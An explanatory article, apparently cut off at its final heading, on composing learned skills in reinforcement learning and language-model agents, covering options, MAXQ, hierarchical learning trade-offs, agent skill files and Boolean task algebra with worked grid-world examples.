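# Composing learned skills and reusing verified components in AI systems

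## Background: agents, skills and guarantees

Skill composition is a way of building artificial intelligence systems that carry out a large task by calling a series of smaller routines, many of them learned. A system stores a routine that worked, reuses it for similar needs, and combines it with others to do tasks it wasn't trained to do as a whole. The idea goes back to the early 1970s in robotics and planning, and developers of language model agents have used it widely since 2023.

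Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in their overview *Discovering Temporal Structure*, name two properties that make the approach attractive. Modularity means one can reuse the solution to a subtask without caring how it works inside. Compositionality means one can recombine such solutions to solve many harder problems. They compare this to writing software. A programmer with unlimited time and a single program to write might choose assembly language, which gives the closest control over memory and speed. In practice, programmers use high-level languages and import libraries, even though the resulting programs are slower. Reuse also raises the question of how much checking a new combination still needs if engineers have already checked every stored routine.

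### A delivery robot

A one-armed wheeled robot that carries parcels between offices might have separate skills for opening doors, crossing corridors and picking up parcels. A skill is a reusable routine with an entry condition (the set of states in which it may start), a way of acting, and an exit condition (the set of states in which it counts as finished). The door skill may start when the robot is within reach of a closed door, and it is finished when the door is open far enough for the robot to pass.

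Real robots work this way. The mobile robot in *From Instruction to Event* (2026) uses a separate skill for each subtask, with numerical conditions for success. To open a drawer, the robot must, among other things, pull it to within 2.5 centimetres of a 7.3-centimetre target. A drawer pulled out 5 centimetres or 9 centimetres passes this test, so the next skill has to work from either position.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

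The standard description of such a robot divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state, which includes where the robot stands, how far the door is open and what the gripper holds. The agent, the part of the system that chooses, takes an action, such as a command to the motors. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule, usually learned, for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. The agent often observes only part of the state, since a camera does not show what is behind a closed door.

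Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial. The agent acts, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward that it can expect. Later rewards count for less than early ones. As Klissarov and colleagues define it, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R$ stands for the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1.

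Skills help by reducing the number of choices the robot has to learn to make. Suppose the robot earns a reward only when a parcel arrives, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the robot issues twenty motor commands a second. Getting through one door in thirteen seconds then takes 260 actions, and each such door on the way reduces the reward's present value to $0.99^{260}$, or about 7%, of what it would otherwise be. The algorithm also has to use a single reward at the end of the trip to work out which of several thousand commands helped. With a door skill, the robot makes one choice instead of 260, and a separate policy, trained on its own reward, controls the motors.

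### Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then usually on good answers that people have written, and then by reinforcement learning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the older form of this last stage, an episode lasts a single step, in which the model gives one response to a prompt and receives a score. A language-model agent acts over many steps and sees only part of its environment. Some of its actions are plain text and don't change the environment, while others look up information or change something.

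*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of WebShop, a test environment that imitates an online shop. The observation is the current web page together with the instruction. The language model reads everything that has happened so far and writes a command, such as a search or a click on the "buy now" button. The shop then returns the next page, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. The language model is the policy here, but it does not have to be. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model as a plain function from prompt to answer, which a designer can also use elsewhere, for example to improve a policy.

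An agent acts through tools, which are functions such as web search or file editing that a developer makes available. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's model, Claude, outputs a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. A separate program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model makes no more requests. The model never runs anything itself, so the surrounding program determines the agent's capabilities, meaning what it can do, such as read files or send data over a network. A developer can remove a capability by leaving out the tool that provides it, although a general tool such as a command line provides many capabilities at once.

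### Three things called a skill

Klissarov and colleagues observe that researchers in reinforcement learning have mostly used the word "skill" informally, and its meaning has broadened further with language-model agents. Li (2026), who surveyed 124 papers for *Dynamic Agent Skills*, distinguishes six kinds of object called skills, from program code to bare labels for what an agent can supposedly do. A coarser division clears up much of the confusion. Someone who says the delivery robot "has a door-opening skill" may mean any of three things.

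In reinforcement learning, a skill is usually a learned policy, formally called an option. For example, a network might turn camera images into motor commands from the moment a robot reaches a door until the door is open. Engineers can run this network on its own, count its successes and swap it for a better one, but they cannot read it as they would read a program.

A skill may instead be a stored program or instruction file that the agent looks up. For a language-model agent, the file can be ordinary prose. Anthropic introduced one format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard that December. Each skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires this file to start with a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow, and the folder may also hold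 scripts. The agent starts with only the names and descriptions, and loads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. Anthropic gives the example of a skill for PDF documents that includes a Python script for extracting a form's fields. The agent can run the script without reading either the script or the document.

People can read, edit and test such files, which is a large advantage. But the entry condition is a short description plus a model's judgement of whether it fits, and the format doesn't require an exit condition. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an exit condition in its definition of an agent's skill, because without one, whatever called the skill can't determine when to resume. By that definition, some SKILL.md folders are instructions rather than complete skills.

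The last possibility is an ability spread through a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large network trained on many jobs may be able to open doors without having an identifiable part for doing so. Klissarov and colleagues count this as a legitimate form of hierarchy, since a single network can encode its skills implicitly. But such a skill can't be stored or replaced separately, and testers mostly have to judge it by the network's behaviour. Files of weight changes that a developer can add to a model, which Li includes, are a borderline case. They exist as separate objects, but they work only with a compatible base model, and checking them still requires testing how the model behaves.

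Evidence about one of these things is weak evidence about another. If a large network combines its latent abilities well, we can infer little about whether two instruction files will work together. A proof about a script covers the script, but not the model that chooses when to run it.

Skills also differ from tools, and the literature distinguishes them in two ways. For Jiang and colleagues, a tool is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it, while a skill may call several tools in order and has its own rules for starting and stopping. Li distinguishes them by who maintains them, so the same Python function is a tool if it comes from outside and a skill if the agent proposes, revises and keeps it. Jiang and colleagues' distinction is more useful for safety because it shows where the decisions that someone has to check are made.

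### Components, systems, tests and proofs

The door skill is a component. The system is the whole robot at work, including all its skills, the program that switches between them, and the building and people around it. A component can meet all its written requirements and the system can still fail. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the Mars Polar Lander as an example in their *STPA Handbook*, a guide to hazard analysis. The spacecraft slowed its fall with descent engines, and its software had to shut them down as soon as sensors in the legs signalled a landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was expected but not covered in the software requirements. No part broke, but the software treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

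Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which studying parts one at a time works. The parts must operate independently and behave the same when examined alone as they do in place. There must be no feedback loops among them, and an analyst must be able to examine their interactions in pairs. A machine's weight is an easy case because it is the sum of the weights of its parts. Leveson and Thomas advocate a rival method of analysis and choose accidents that support it, but their list is useful whatever one thinks of the method, because it replaces a vague worry about wholes and parts with assumptions that one can check.

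A single component can be checked by testing or by proof. Testing means running it on some inputs and examining the results. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all $2^{54}$ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". A proof uses logic to derive the component's behaviour from its internal structure. As Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization*, tests check a specification on finitely many inputs, while proofs check it on all possible ones.

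The weak point of a proof is the specification. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4 and another expects 1, 3, 4, so a program proved correct for one reading is wrong for the other. The same problem arose in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), where AI agents wrote a large collection of security software. Machine-checked proofs ruled out whole classes of defects, but standard test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications caught some errors that the proofs had missed. A learned door policy is even harder to verify, because a proof about it needs a mathematical description of doors, cameras and friction, and holds only as far as that description is accurate. Such assumptions belong in a component's contract, which states what the component guarantees if they hold. The evidence for a contract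 may be a test, a statistical bound or a proof.

### Three questions about one delivery

Engineers can divide the delivery job into skills in more than one way, even for the part where the robot goes through a door. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) divides this part into approaching the door, opening it and walking through. The robot must first place its feet so that its arm can reach, then work against a spring that closes the door, then keep its balance while the door pushes from the side. In *Video2DoorTraversal* (2026), one policy coordinates the base and the arm throughout, and the robot, a mobile manipulator rather than a humanoid, gets through in about 13 seconds without slow transitions between stages. Any division also involves a trade-off. Klissarov and colleagues point out that an agent with a ready-made door skill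 doesn't have to learn the motor control, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, where a more flexible policy might have succeeded.

Whether a robot's skills will work in a new building depends partly on how well each skill generalises. The policy in *Video2DoorTraversal*, trained on a simulated copy of one door, succeeded in 25, 31 and 29 of 35 trials on three new doors of similar structure, or 81% overall. This is encouraging for similar doors but gives no evidence about revolving ones. A new building may also require familiar skills in an unfamiliar order, such as opening two doors in a row with a parcel already in the gripper. Success on combinations of known skills that did not occur in training is called compositional generalisation, and trials of one skill at a time do not measure it.

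Skills that are safe individually may not make a safe delivery when combined. Reliability falls as the number of steps grows. Dijkstra noted that if each of $N$ components is correct with probability $p$, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like $p^N$. Similarly, a robot that gets through 81% of doors has about a 43% chance of getting through four, if the outcomes are independent. Better skills would raise that figure, but they would not remove the kind of fault that destroyed the lander. Suppose that the parcel skill never drops a parcel and that the corridor skill has never touched a person in thousands of trials. The parcel skill finishes with a tall box held in front of the camera, and the corridor skill starts. If the gripper was empty in every corridor trial, those trials provide very little evidence about this run, and a proof that assumed a clear view would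 not apply either.

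## What makes a sub-routine reusable

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced a definition of a skill that is now widely adopted in reinforcement learning. It calls a skill an option and defines it by three parts, $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$, or entry condition, contains the states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi$ chooses actions while the option runs. The termination rule $\beta$ gives the probability that the option stops on arriving in each state. For the delivery robot's door skill, $\beta$ would be 1 once the door is open far enough.

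The termination rule covers giving up as well as finishing. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, a robot docks with its battery charger using a policy that works only while the charger is in sight. The option's $\beta$ is 1 when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger, so a program that calls this option has to check the state afterwards to find out whether the robot docked. A time limit is slightly more complicated, because the option has to track how long it has been running, which the current state alone doesn't contain.

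A single motor command also counts as an option, one that always lasts one step. An agent can therefore use the same method to choose between "turn the wrist one degree" and "open the door", provided it can compare options that take different amounts of time.

### Comparing choices of different lengths

Suppose the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$ at step $t$, and the option stops $k$ steps later in state $s'$. The return splits at that point:

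$$G_t = \left(R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}\right) + \gamma^k G_{t+k}$$

The bracket is the reward that the agent collects while the option runs. The rest comes later, so it shrinks by a factor of $\gamma^k$. Both $k$ and $s'$ can vary from run to run. Averaging over them gives $r(s,o)$, the expected value of the bracket, and

$$p(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(o \text{ stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps}).$$

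If the agent makes the best available choice each time an option ends, the value of starting $o$ in $s$ is

$$Q(s,o) = r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\, \max_{o'} Q(s',o').$$

When every option lasts one step, this is the ordinary value equation of reinforcement learning. With longer options, $p$ already accounts for delay, so a slow skill scores lower than a quick one that ends in the same place. The equation does not include the steps inside the option, so an engineer could swap one door skill for another with the same $r$ and $p$ without changing any value in the system.

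Suppose three rooms stand in a row, each five cells by five, with a one-cell doorway in the middle of each dividing wall. A robot starts in a far corner of the first room and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the second doorway. It needs 7 moves to reach the first doorway and 6 more to reach the second, which makes 13 decisions, or 2 if it has an option for going to the next doorway. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first option has $r = 0$ and $p = 0.9^7$, about 0.48. The second has $r = 0.9^5$, about 0.59, because the reward arrives on its sixth step. Multiplying the first option's $p$ by the second's $r$ gives $0.9^{12}$, about 0.28, which is also the value of making the 13 moves one at a time.

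The options leave the value of the route unchanged but make it much easier to find. Only 15 of the $4^{13}$, or about 67 million, sequences of 13 moves reach the second doorway, so a robot choosing moves at random has about a 1 in 4.5 million chance of getting there. If it can also choose the doorway option, it has five choices at the start and five at the first doorway, so it has a 1 in 25 chance of picking the option both times.

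This example favors options because the goal is a place where one of them ends. Sutton and colleagues tested both cases in a grid of four rooms, where moves went in the intended direction two-thirds of the time. They gave the agent eight options, each leading from a room to one of its two hallways, and had it plan by applying the value equation to every cell in repeated sweeps. With the goal in a hallway, the agent had a complete optimal plan after two sweeps, whereas with single moves the region of correct values grew by one cell per sweep. With the goal in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the task. When the agent planned with both options and single moves, the region of accurate values grew cell by cell until it reached the first hallway, then room by room, and the values were nearly correct everywhere by the fourth sweep.

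### MAXQ and the taxi

In the simplest use of options, a programmer writes each option's policy. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008), the programmer writes only the goal of each subtask, and the agent learns the policy. A MAXQ subtask consists of a test for when it ends, a list of the actions and other subtasks it may call, and a pseudo-reward. The pseudo-reward scores the states where the subtask may end and is used only in training.

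Dietterich's example is a taxi in a five-by-five grid. It must collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to another. Each action costs 1, and a delivery earns 20. The whole job calls two subtasks, Get and Put, and both of these call Navigate, with the target as a parameter. The value of choosing $a$ within subtask $i$ is a sum of two terms:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

$V(a,s)$ is the reward expected from $a$ itself. $C(i,s,a)$, the completion function, is the reward expected from the rest of $i$ after $a$ ends. Suppose the passenger is one square away and wants to go to a place seven squares further on. The first move earns a reward of $-1$ and completes Navigate, which adds 0. Completing Get adds $-1$ for the pickup. Completing the whole job adds 12, which is 20 for the delivery minus 1 for each of the seven moves and 1 for the putdown. The total is $-1 + 0 - 1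 + 12 = 10$.

This split explains why the taxi can reuse Navigate. The expected reward from driving to a given place depends on where the taxi is, but not on whether it is carrying a passenger, so Get and Put can share one learned routine. The caller's completion function accounts for the rest of the job.

The split can break even when the skill itself stays the same. Dietterich adds a fuel tank to the taxi and a penalty of 20 for running out. The fuel level should not affect the taxi's route to a given place, but the expected reward of a single move now depends on it, so Navigate's state has to include it. Dietterich has the programmer divide the reward so that the part for moves goes to Navigate and the penalty for running out goes to the top level. Whether a routine is reusable therefore depends partly on how the designer assigns rewards and penalties.

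### Best for the part, best for the whole

A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. Dietterich's learning algorithm is designed to reach only recursive optimality, which can result in a lower total reward, as a simple maze example shows.

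A robot in the left-hand of two rooms has to reach a goal in the right-hand room in as few moves as possible. The left-hand room has two doors. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. One subtask, Exit, ends when the robot leaves the room by either door. If the robot starts 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower, the best policy for Exit takes the lower door, and the robot reaches the goal in 8 moves. The upper door would take 6. The 8-move policy is recursively optimal, but it isn't hierarchically optimal because the hierarchy also allows the 6-move route.

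The programmer can close the gap by giving the two exits pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6, but those numbers are right only for this goal. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which covers hierarchical learning as an application, describes another fix, in which the programmer passes the relevant facts, such as the destination, to the subtask as parameters. The subtask then has more cases to learn. The programmer can also define one subtask per door and let the caller choose between them. Dietterich notes that earlier researchers hadn't noticed the problem because they used subtasks with a single end state, where it can't arise. A narrow exit condition thus makes a skill easier to reuse but gives the caller more skills to choose from.

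A badly chosen exit condition can lengthen the route or even keep the robot from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the programmer also defines the right-hand subtask as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most cells a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left-hand room, where Exit sends it out again. This repeats forever, even though both subtasks succeed every time.

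Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best policy overall. In a variant of the taxi task, the passenger changes destination 30% of the time just after setting off, and a taxi that must finish Navigate drives to the old address first. The agent can avoid this by choosing again at every step and dropping the current skill when another choice has a higher value. Dietterich found that this restored optimal performance in the taxi task, and Sutton and colleagues proposed the same kind of interruption for options. But an interrupted skill can stop in states where its own termination rule would have kept it going, so an engineer can no longer rely on what they know about where it ends.

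### Where to cut

In the examples so far, a programmer chose the subtasks. Methods that find subtasks automatically differ mainly in the criterion they use for a good boundary between them.

Many methods look for bottlenecks, which are small sets of states that the agent must pass through to reach a larger region. Klissarov and colleagues describe three ways to find them. One picks out states that occur in successful runs but not in failed ones. Another treats states as points in a network, with possible moves as links, and finds the weakest set of links whose removal separates the start from the goal. The third counts how many of the shortest paths between other states pass through a given state. If a single doorway joins two rooms of 25 cells each, the shortest paths between all 625 pairs of cells in different rooms pass through it. Because bottlenecks depend on the building's layout, they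 often remain useful when the goal moves. Such methods usually assume that the agent can list the states and visit them repeatedly, which is unrealistic for a robot whose camera never produces the same image twice. Spectral methods avoid listing the states by training a neural network to approximate the large-scale structure of the state space. A bottleneck is a poor place to divide a task when the difficult part lies elsewhere, such as in the middle of a room, and an open hall may have no bottleneck at all.

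Other methods look for segments that recur in many solutions and store each one as a skill, so that the solutions become shorter to write down. This assumes that solutions repeat themselves. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) roughly estimates the difficulty of learning from experience as the number of available actions multiplied by the average length of the shortest solution. With 4 actions and solutions of 20 steps, that is 80. Adding a skill as a fifth action lowers the estimate to 60 if it shortens solutions to 12 steps, but raises it to 90 if it shortens them only to 18. In this case a skill has to cut solution length by more than a fifth to lower the estimate, and a segment that is frequent but short may not. Fixed action sequences also ignore the state. A skill with a loop, such as "keep going until you reach a wall", can replace many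 sequences of different lengths.

A system can also learn its subgoals from the task's reward. In feudal reinforcement learning, a high-level manager sets subgoals and rewards a low-level worker for reaching them. In the option-critic method, the agent gradually adjusts its options' policies and termination rules as it learns the task. This approach assumes that reward arrives often enough to learn from, which isn't the case when the only reward comes at the end of a long task such as a delivery. Task reward also does little to keep skills at a useful length. Single actions can always achieve the best possible value, so task reward alone doesn't favor one skill of twenty steps over twenty skills of one step. A system can also succeed at one task without dividing it into skills that suit the next.

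The newest approach has a language model propose the subgoals. The model might name them in words, judge an agent's progress towards them or write their rewards as program code. In *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026), a language model interprets the mission for a team of robots and supplies a sequence of subgoals, and the system learns 2.3 times as fast as one without a hierarchy. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the language model's subgoals from that of having any hierarchy. The approach also assumes that the steps people describe in words match steps the robot can carry out and detect. "Secure the stairwell" is a sensible subgoal for a human team, but a poor one for a robot if no sensor reading corresponds to "secure".

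### When hierarchy helps and when it hurts

In theory, the gain can be large. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that learns its skills and how to choose among them at the same time. Suppose the agent has $A$ actions and episodes of $N$ steps to find one small reward in a building with $M$ rooms of $S$ cells each. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the paper's bound for an ordinary learner to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value is about $MSAN^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For the hierarchical learner it is $SAN^2/\varepsilon^2$, because what the agent learns in one room applies in all of them. With a hundred rooms, the hierarchical learner's bound is a hundred times smaller than the ordinary learner's.

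These are upper limits on what each algorithm needs, so they don't prove that the ordinary learner must be slower in practice. The hierarchical learner also has an easier target, since it seeks only the best policy within the hierarchy. The proof also requires that every room work the same way, and that every improvement in a skill bring the states where it ends closer to those where the best version ends. The room with two doors violates the second requirement. When the robot is equally far from both doors, two policies are equally good for Exit but end in different places, so the higher level can't learn a consistent outcome for Exit.

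In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned faster than ordinary learning only when subtasks could leave out irrelevant parts of the state. In the taxi task with the changeable passenger, averaged over 100 training runs, MAXQ reached the best performance its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and ordinary learning took roughly twice as long. When every subtask had to include the full state, MAXQ took longer to converge than ordinary learning. The pattern was the same in a ten-by-ten maze with 100 possible goals, where MAXQ learned about three times as fast as ordinary learning when irrelevant facts were left out, but much more slowly when they were included. Letting MAXQ choose again at every step shortened its routes through the maze by about one move on average, and ordinary learning eventually found routes about one move shorter still.

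Li and colleagues looked for a way to predict which environments benefit. They used two grid worlds, a sliding-tile puzzle and a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube, and gave each one 31 sets of fixed action sequences, most of them random. They compared learning with and without these sets under four algorithms. The best set helped more in environments whose solutions compressed well, and options found by a separate learning method followed the same pattern. Four environments are weak evidence for a trend, but a proof supports it for environments without randomness where no sequence of actions solves two different starting states. The proof uses a measure of incompressibility that runs from 0 to 1. With four basic actions, once that measure reaches about 0.945, adding any set of fixed sequences increases their estimate of how hard it is to learn from experience.

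They also prove that the same skills can make a goal easier to find but make it harder to learn from the resulting experience. A random explorer does better whenever a skill raises its chance of reaching the goal. But a learner has to estimate a value for every action in every state, and each new skill adds more values to estimate.

This may explain a result that Sahni, Tejani and colleagues (2017) reported in *Learning to Compose Skills*. They trained six skills, for collecting or evading objects of three colours in a game like Pac-Man, using about 3 million steps in all. An agent that had the trained skills as options alongside its ordinary actions did worse on every problem than an agent starting from scratch. They attributed this to the larger number of actions. The skills were sound, since a small network trained to blend them learned faster than the agent starting from scratch.

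Skills also have to save at least as many training steps as it takes to discover and train them. Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a task's structure can take more experience than solving the task directly. If skills take 3 million steps to learn and save 100,000 on each new task, they break even at the thirtieth task. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, found that a hierarchical agent trained on one goal learned a second goal faster than an agent starting from scratch and ended with a higher reward. That comparison should also count the steps spent on the first goal, unless the agent needed to learn that goal anyway.

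### From options to agent skills

Definitions of skills for language-model agents now closely resemble the definition of an option in reinforcement learning. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent skill as a condition, a policy, a termination criterion and a reusable interface.

| | Option | MAXQ subtask | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A set of states | Any state where its end test is false | A yes-or-no judgement of relevance, from the observation and the goal |
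| Action | A policy over actions | A learned policy over actions and other subtasks | A procedure for the agent to carry out |
| Stop | A probability for each state | An end test | A criterion for completion |
| Link to other skills | The shared state | The shared state and the completion function | An explicit interface |

An initiation set lists the states in which the option may start, whatever the agent's goal, whereas the agent skill's condition indicates whether the skill is relevant to that goal. A relevant skill may still be impossible to run. For example, a skill for filling in PDF forms is relevant to a request about a tax form even if the file is a scanned image with no fields. The condition also relies on what the agent observes, which may omit an important fact.

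Options have no interface and don't need one, because they all act on the same state. Wherever one stops, the next can check that state to see whether it may start. Two agent skills may share only some files and text, so somebody has to specify what passes between them and in what form.

Agent skills have no equivalent of $r$ and $p$, the estimates of the reward a skill will earn and the state it will leave behind. Benchmarks provide a rough substitute for $r$. Ding and colleagues report that in SkillsBench, a set of 86 tasks, skills prepared by people raised pass rates by between 4.5 percentage points in software engineering and 51.9 in healthcare. But a pass rate does not describe the state of the files, open sessions or conversation from which the next skill has to start.

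## Combining skills by logical rules

Options run one after another, but an agent can also merge skills into a single new behaviour. A robot that has learned to fetch blue objects and to fetch boxes might fetch a blue box, or something that is neither blue nor a box, without more training. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) gave exact rules for combining skills with "or", "and" and "not".

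Combining two tasks with "and" means the agent must reach one goal that both tasks reward, such as a blue box when one task rewards blue objects and the other rewards boxes. These rules don't cover tasks done in sequence, such as fetching a blue ball and then a red box.

### A value for every goal

In the algebra, a goal is a state in which the agent can end the episode, and a task is a set of wanted goals. In each state, an ordinary value function gives each action a single number, the return from heading for the best goal. An extended value function $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ gives a separate number for each goal $g$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then going to $g$ by the best route. During training, an agent aiming for $g$ that ends at another goal receives a penalty large enough to outweigh any benefit of an easier route. It therefore learns how to reach every goal, including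 unwanted ones.

For two tasks $A$ and $B$, the rules are

$$\bar Q_{A \text{ or } B} = \max(\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B)$$

$$\bar Q_{A \text{ and } B} = \min(\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B)$$

$$\bar Q_{\text{not } A} = \bar Q_{\text{all}} + \bar Q_{\text{none}} - \bar Q_A$$

where "all" is the task that wants every goal and "none" is the task that wants no goal. The agent applies the rule to each combination of state, goal and action, then takes the action with the highest value for any goal.

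The rules work because each extended value is a sum of two parts:

$$\bar Q_A(s,g,a) = G(s,g,a) + r_A(g)$$

$G$ is the reward collected on the way to $g$, which is the same for every task, and $r_A(g)$ is the final reward that task $A$ gives at $g$. The larger of two extended values is therefore $G$ plus the larger of the two final rewards, which is exactly the value for "A or B". By the same reasoning, the smaller of the two is the value for "A and B". The rule for "not" swaps the high and low final rewards.

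### Four rooms and two skills

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried the rules in a grid of four rooms with a goal at the centre of each. Every move costs 0.1. The agent ends the episode by choosing to stay on a goal, which earns 2 if the task wants that goal and −0.1 if it doesn't. The agent trains on two base tasks. North wants either of the two northern goals, and West wants either of the two western ones. These two tasks are enough to describe all 16 sets of goals:

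| Goals wanted | Expressions | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | North and not North | 1 |
| One | North and West; North and not West; West and not North; neither | 4 |
| Two | North; West; not North; not West; exactly one of them; both or neither | 6 |
| Three | "Not" applied to each of the one-goal expressions | 4 |
| Four | North or not North | 1 |

In general, $K$ base tasks can distinguish $2^K$ goals and be combined into $2^{2^K}$ tasks, so three base tasks give 256 tasks. With "or" alone, two base tasks give only three tasks.

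As an example of a combined policy, suppose each room is five cells by five, with a one-cell doorway in the middle of each shared wall. North is at the top of the map. The robot stands in the southeast room, right beside the doorway to the southwest room, and its task is "North and West", which only the northwest goal satisfies. The table compares two of its moves. If it moves left, it can reach the northwest goal in 10 moves altogether, which is worth $2 - 1.0 = 1.0$.

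| Goal | North: left | North: up | West: left | West: up | Minimum: left | Minimum: up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Northeast | 1.0 | 1.2 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Southwest | −0.5 | −0.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Southeast | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best goal | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Under the minimum rule, moving left is worth 1.0 and moving up 0.8, so the robot correctly goes left.

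The first four numbers in the bottom row are the ordinary values, and taking their minimum gives the wrong move. Moving left scores 1.0 (the smaller of 1.0 and 1.6), while moving up scores 1.2 (the smaller of 1.2 and 1.4). The robot goes up because that brings it closer to the northeast goal without taking it far from the southwest one, but neither goal satisfies both tasks. After two moves up, it is in a corner of the room, six moves from each goal. Any further move would take it away from one of them, so it stays there forever. In this room, the ordinary functions contain no information about the northwest goal, because for each task another goal is nearer.

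Earlier methods for combining tasks with "and" were approximate. Some averaged the rewards of the two tasks, so the agent still received some reward for reaching goals that satisfied only one task. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *Automata-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Skill Composition*, added the two value functions as an optimistic first estimate, then corrected it using experience stored from the original training.

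### What the rules assume

The proofs require all tasks to share the same states, actions and dynamics, and every action to have a deterministic outcome. The tasks may differ only in their rewards at the goals, and for the full algebra those rewards may take only two values. A parcel that changes how a robot drives violates the requirement of shared dynamics. A task that penalizes the robot for crossing a wet floor violates the requirement that tasks differ only at the goals, because the penalty comes earlier.

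Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested small violations of the assumptions by giving the agent extra rewards along the way, letting the tasks end in different states, and making moves sometimes slip in the wrong direction. Across the 16 tasks, most of the combined policies were still optimal or close to it. The rules also worked in a video game where the agent sees only an image. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

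Two expressions might surprise a user. "Not North" means ending somewhere other than a northern goal, so the robot may still drive through the northern rooms on its way. No goal satisfies "North and not North", but the combined policy still makes the robot act. Because each step is penalised, the robot in the example goes to the southeast goal, two moves away, and stops there even though that goal is unwanted. A program can catch this case by checking whether the set of wanted goals is empty.

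### What the algebra composes

*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows a further consequence of the sum $G + r$. For any single goal, a task's extended values equal those of the "all" task if the goal is wanted in that task, and those of the "none" task if it isn't. This is why North and West have the same numbers in the northwest row of the table above. An agent can therefore learn just the "all" and "none" functions, find the set of wanted goals by ordinary set operations, and copy the matching values for each goal. With 16 goals, the original method learns six functions (four base tasks plus "all" and "none"), but two are enough.

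The algebra thus combines sets of goals without changing what the agent knows about reaching each one. Training on either base task already teaches the agent how to reach all four goals, so getting 16 tasks from two is less surprising. The result is still useful because a person can state a new task in words and the agent can start on it at once. But it is not evidence that an agent can reach a goal it has never practised reaching.

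In experiments with 4, 8 and 16 goals, learning the extra base tasks did not improve final performance, and it could reduce performance when moves were unreliable. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that "not" is the main cause, because it combines three imperfect estimates, whereas the maximum and minimum each return one of their inputs unchanged. With 16 goals and half of all moves going astray, the original method's shortfall against the two-function method grew from 0.2 to 2.3 as the share of negated terms rose from under 20% to over 80%, although few tasks fell at either extreme. The difference disappeared in the video game, where only one of the five tasks used "not".

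When outcomes are random, knowing how to reach each goal separately may not be enough. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove this with an agent that has one action for every set of goals. Each action takes the agent to a random goal in its set, with a penalty of 0.5 divided by the square of the set's size. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching goal 1 or goal 2. The action for goal 1 alone returns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The action for both returns $1 - 0.125 = 0.875$, and adding a third, unwanted goal lowers the return to about 0.61. But an agent that values each goal separately never picks the action for both, because that action reaches each goal only half the time. Every set of wanted goals has its own best action here, so with $n$ goals there are $2^n - 1$ different policies to learn.

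### Choosing among stored policies

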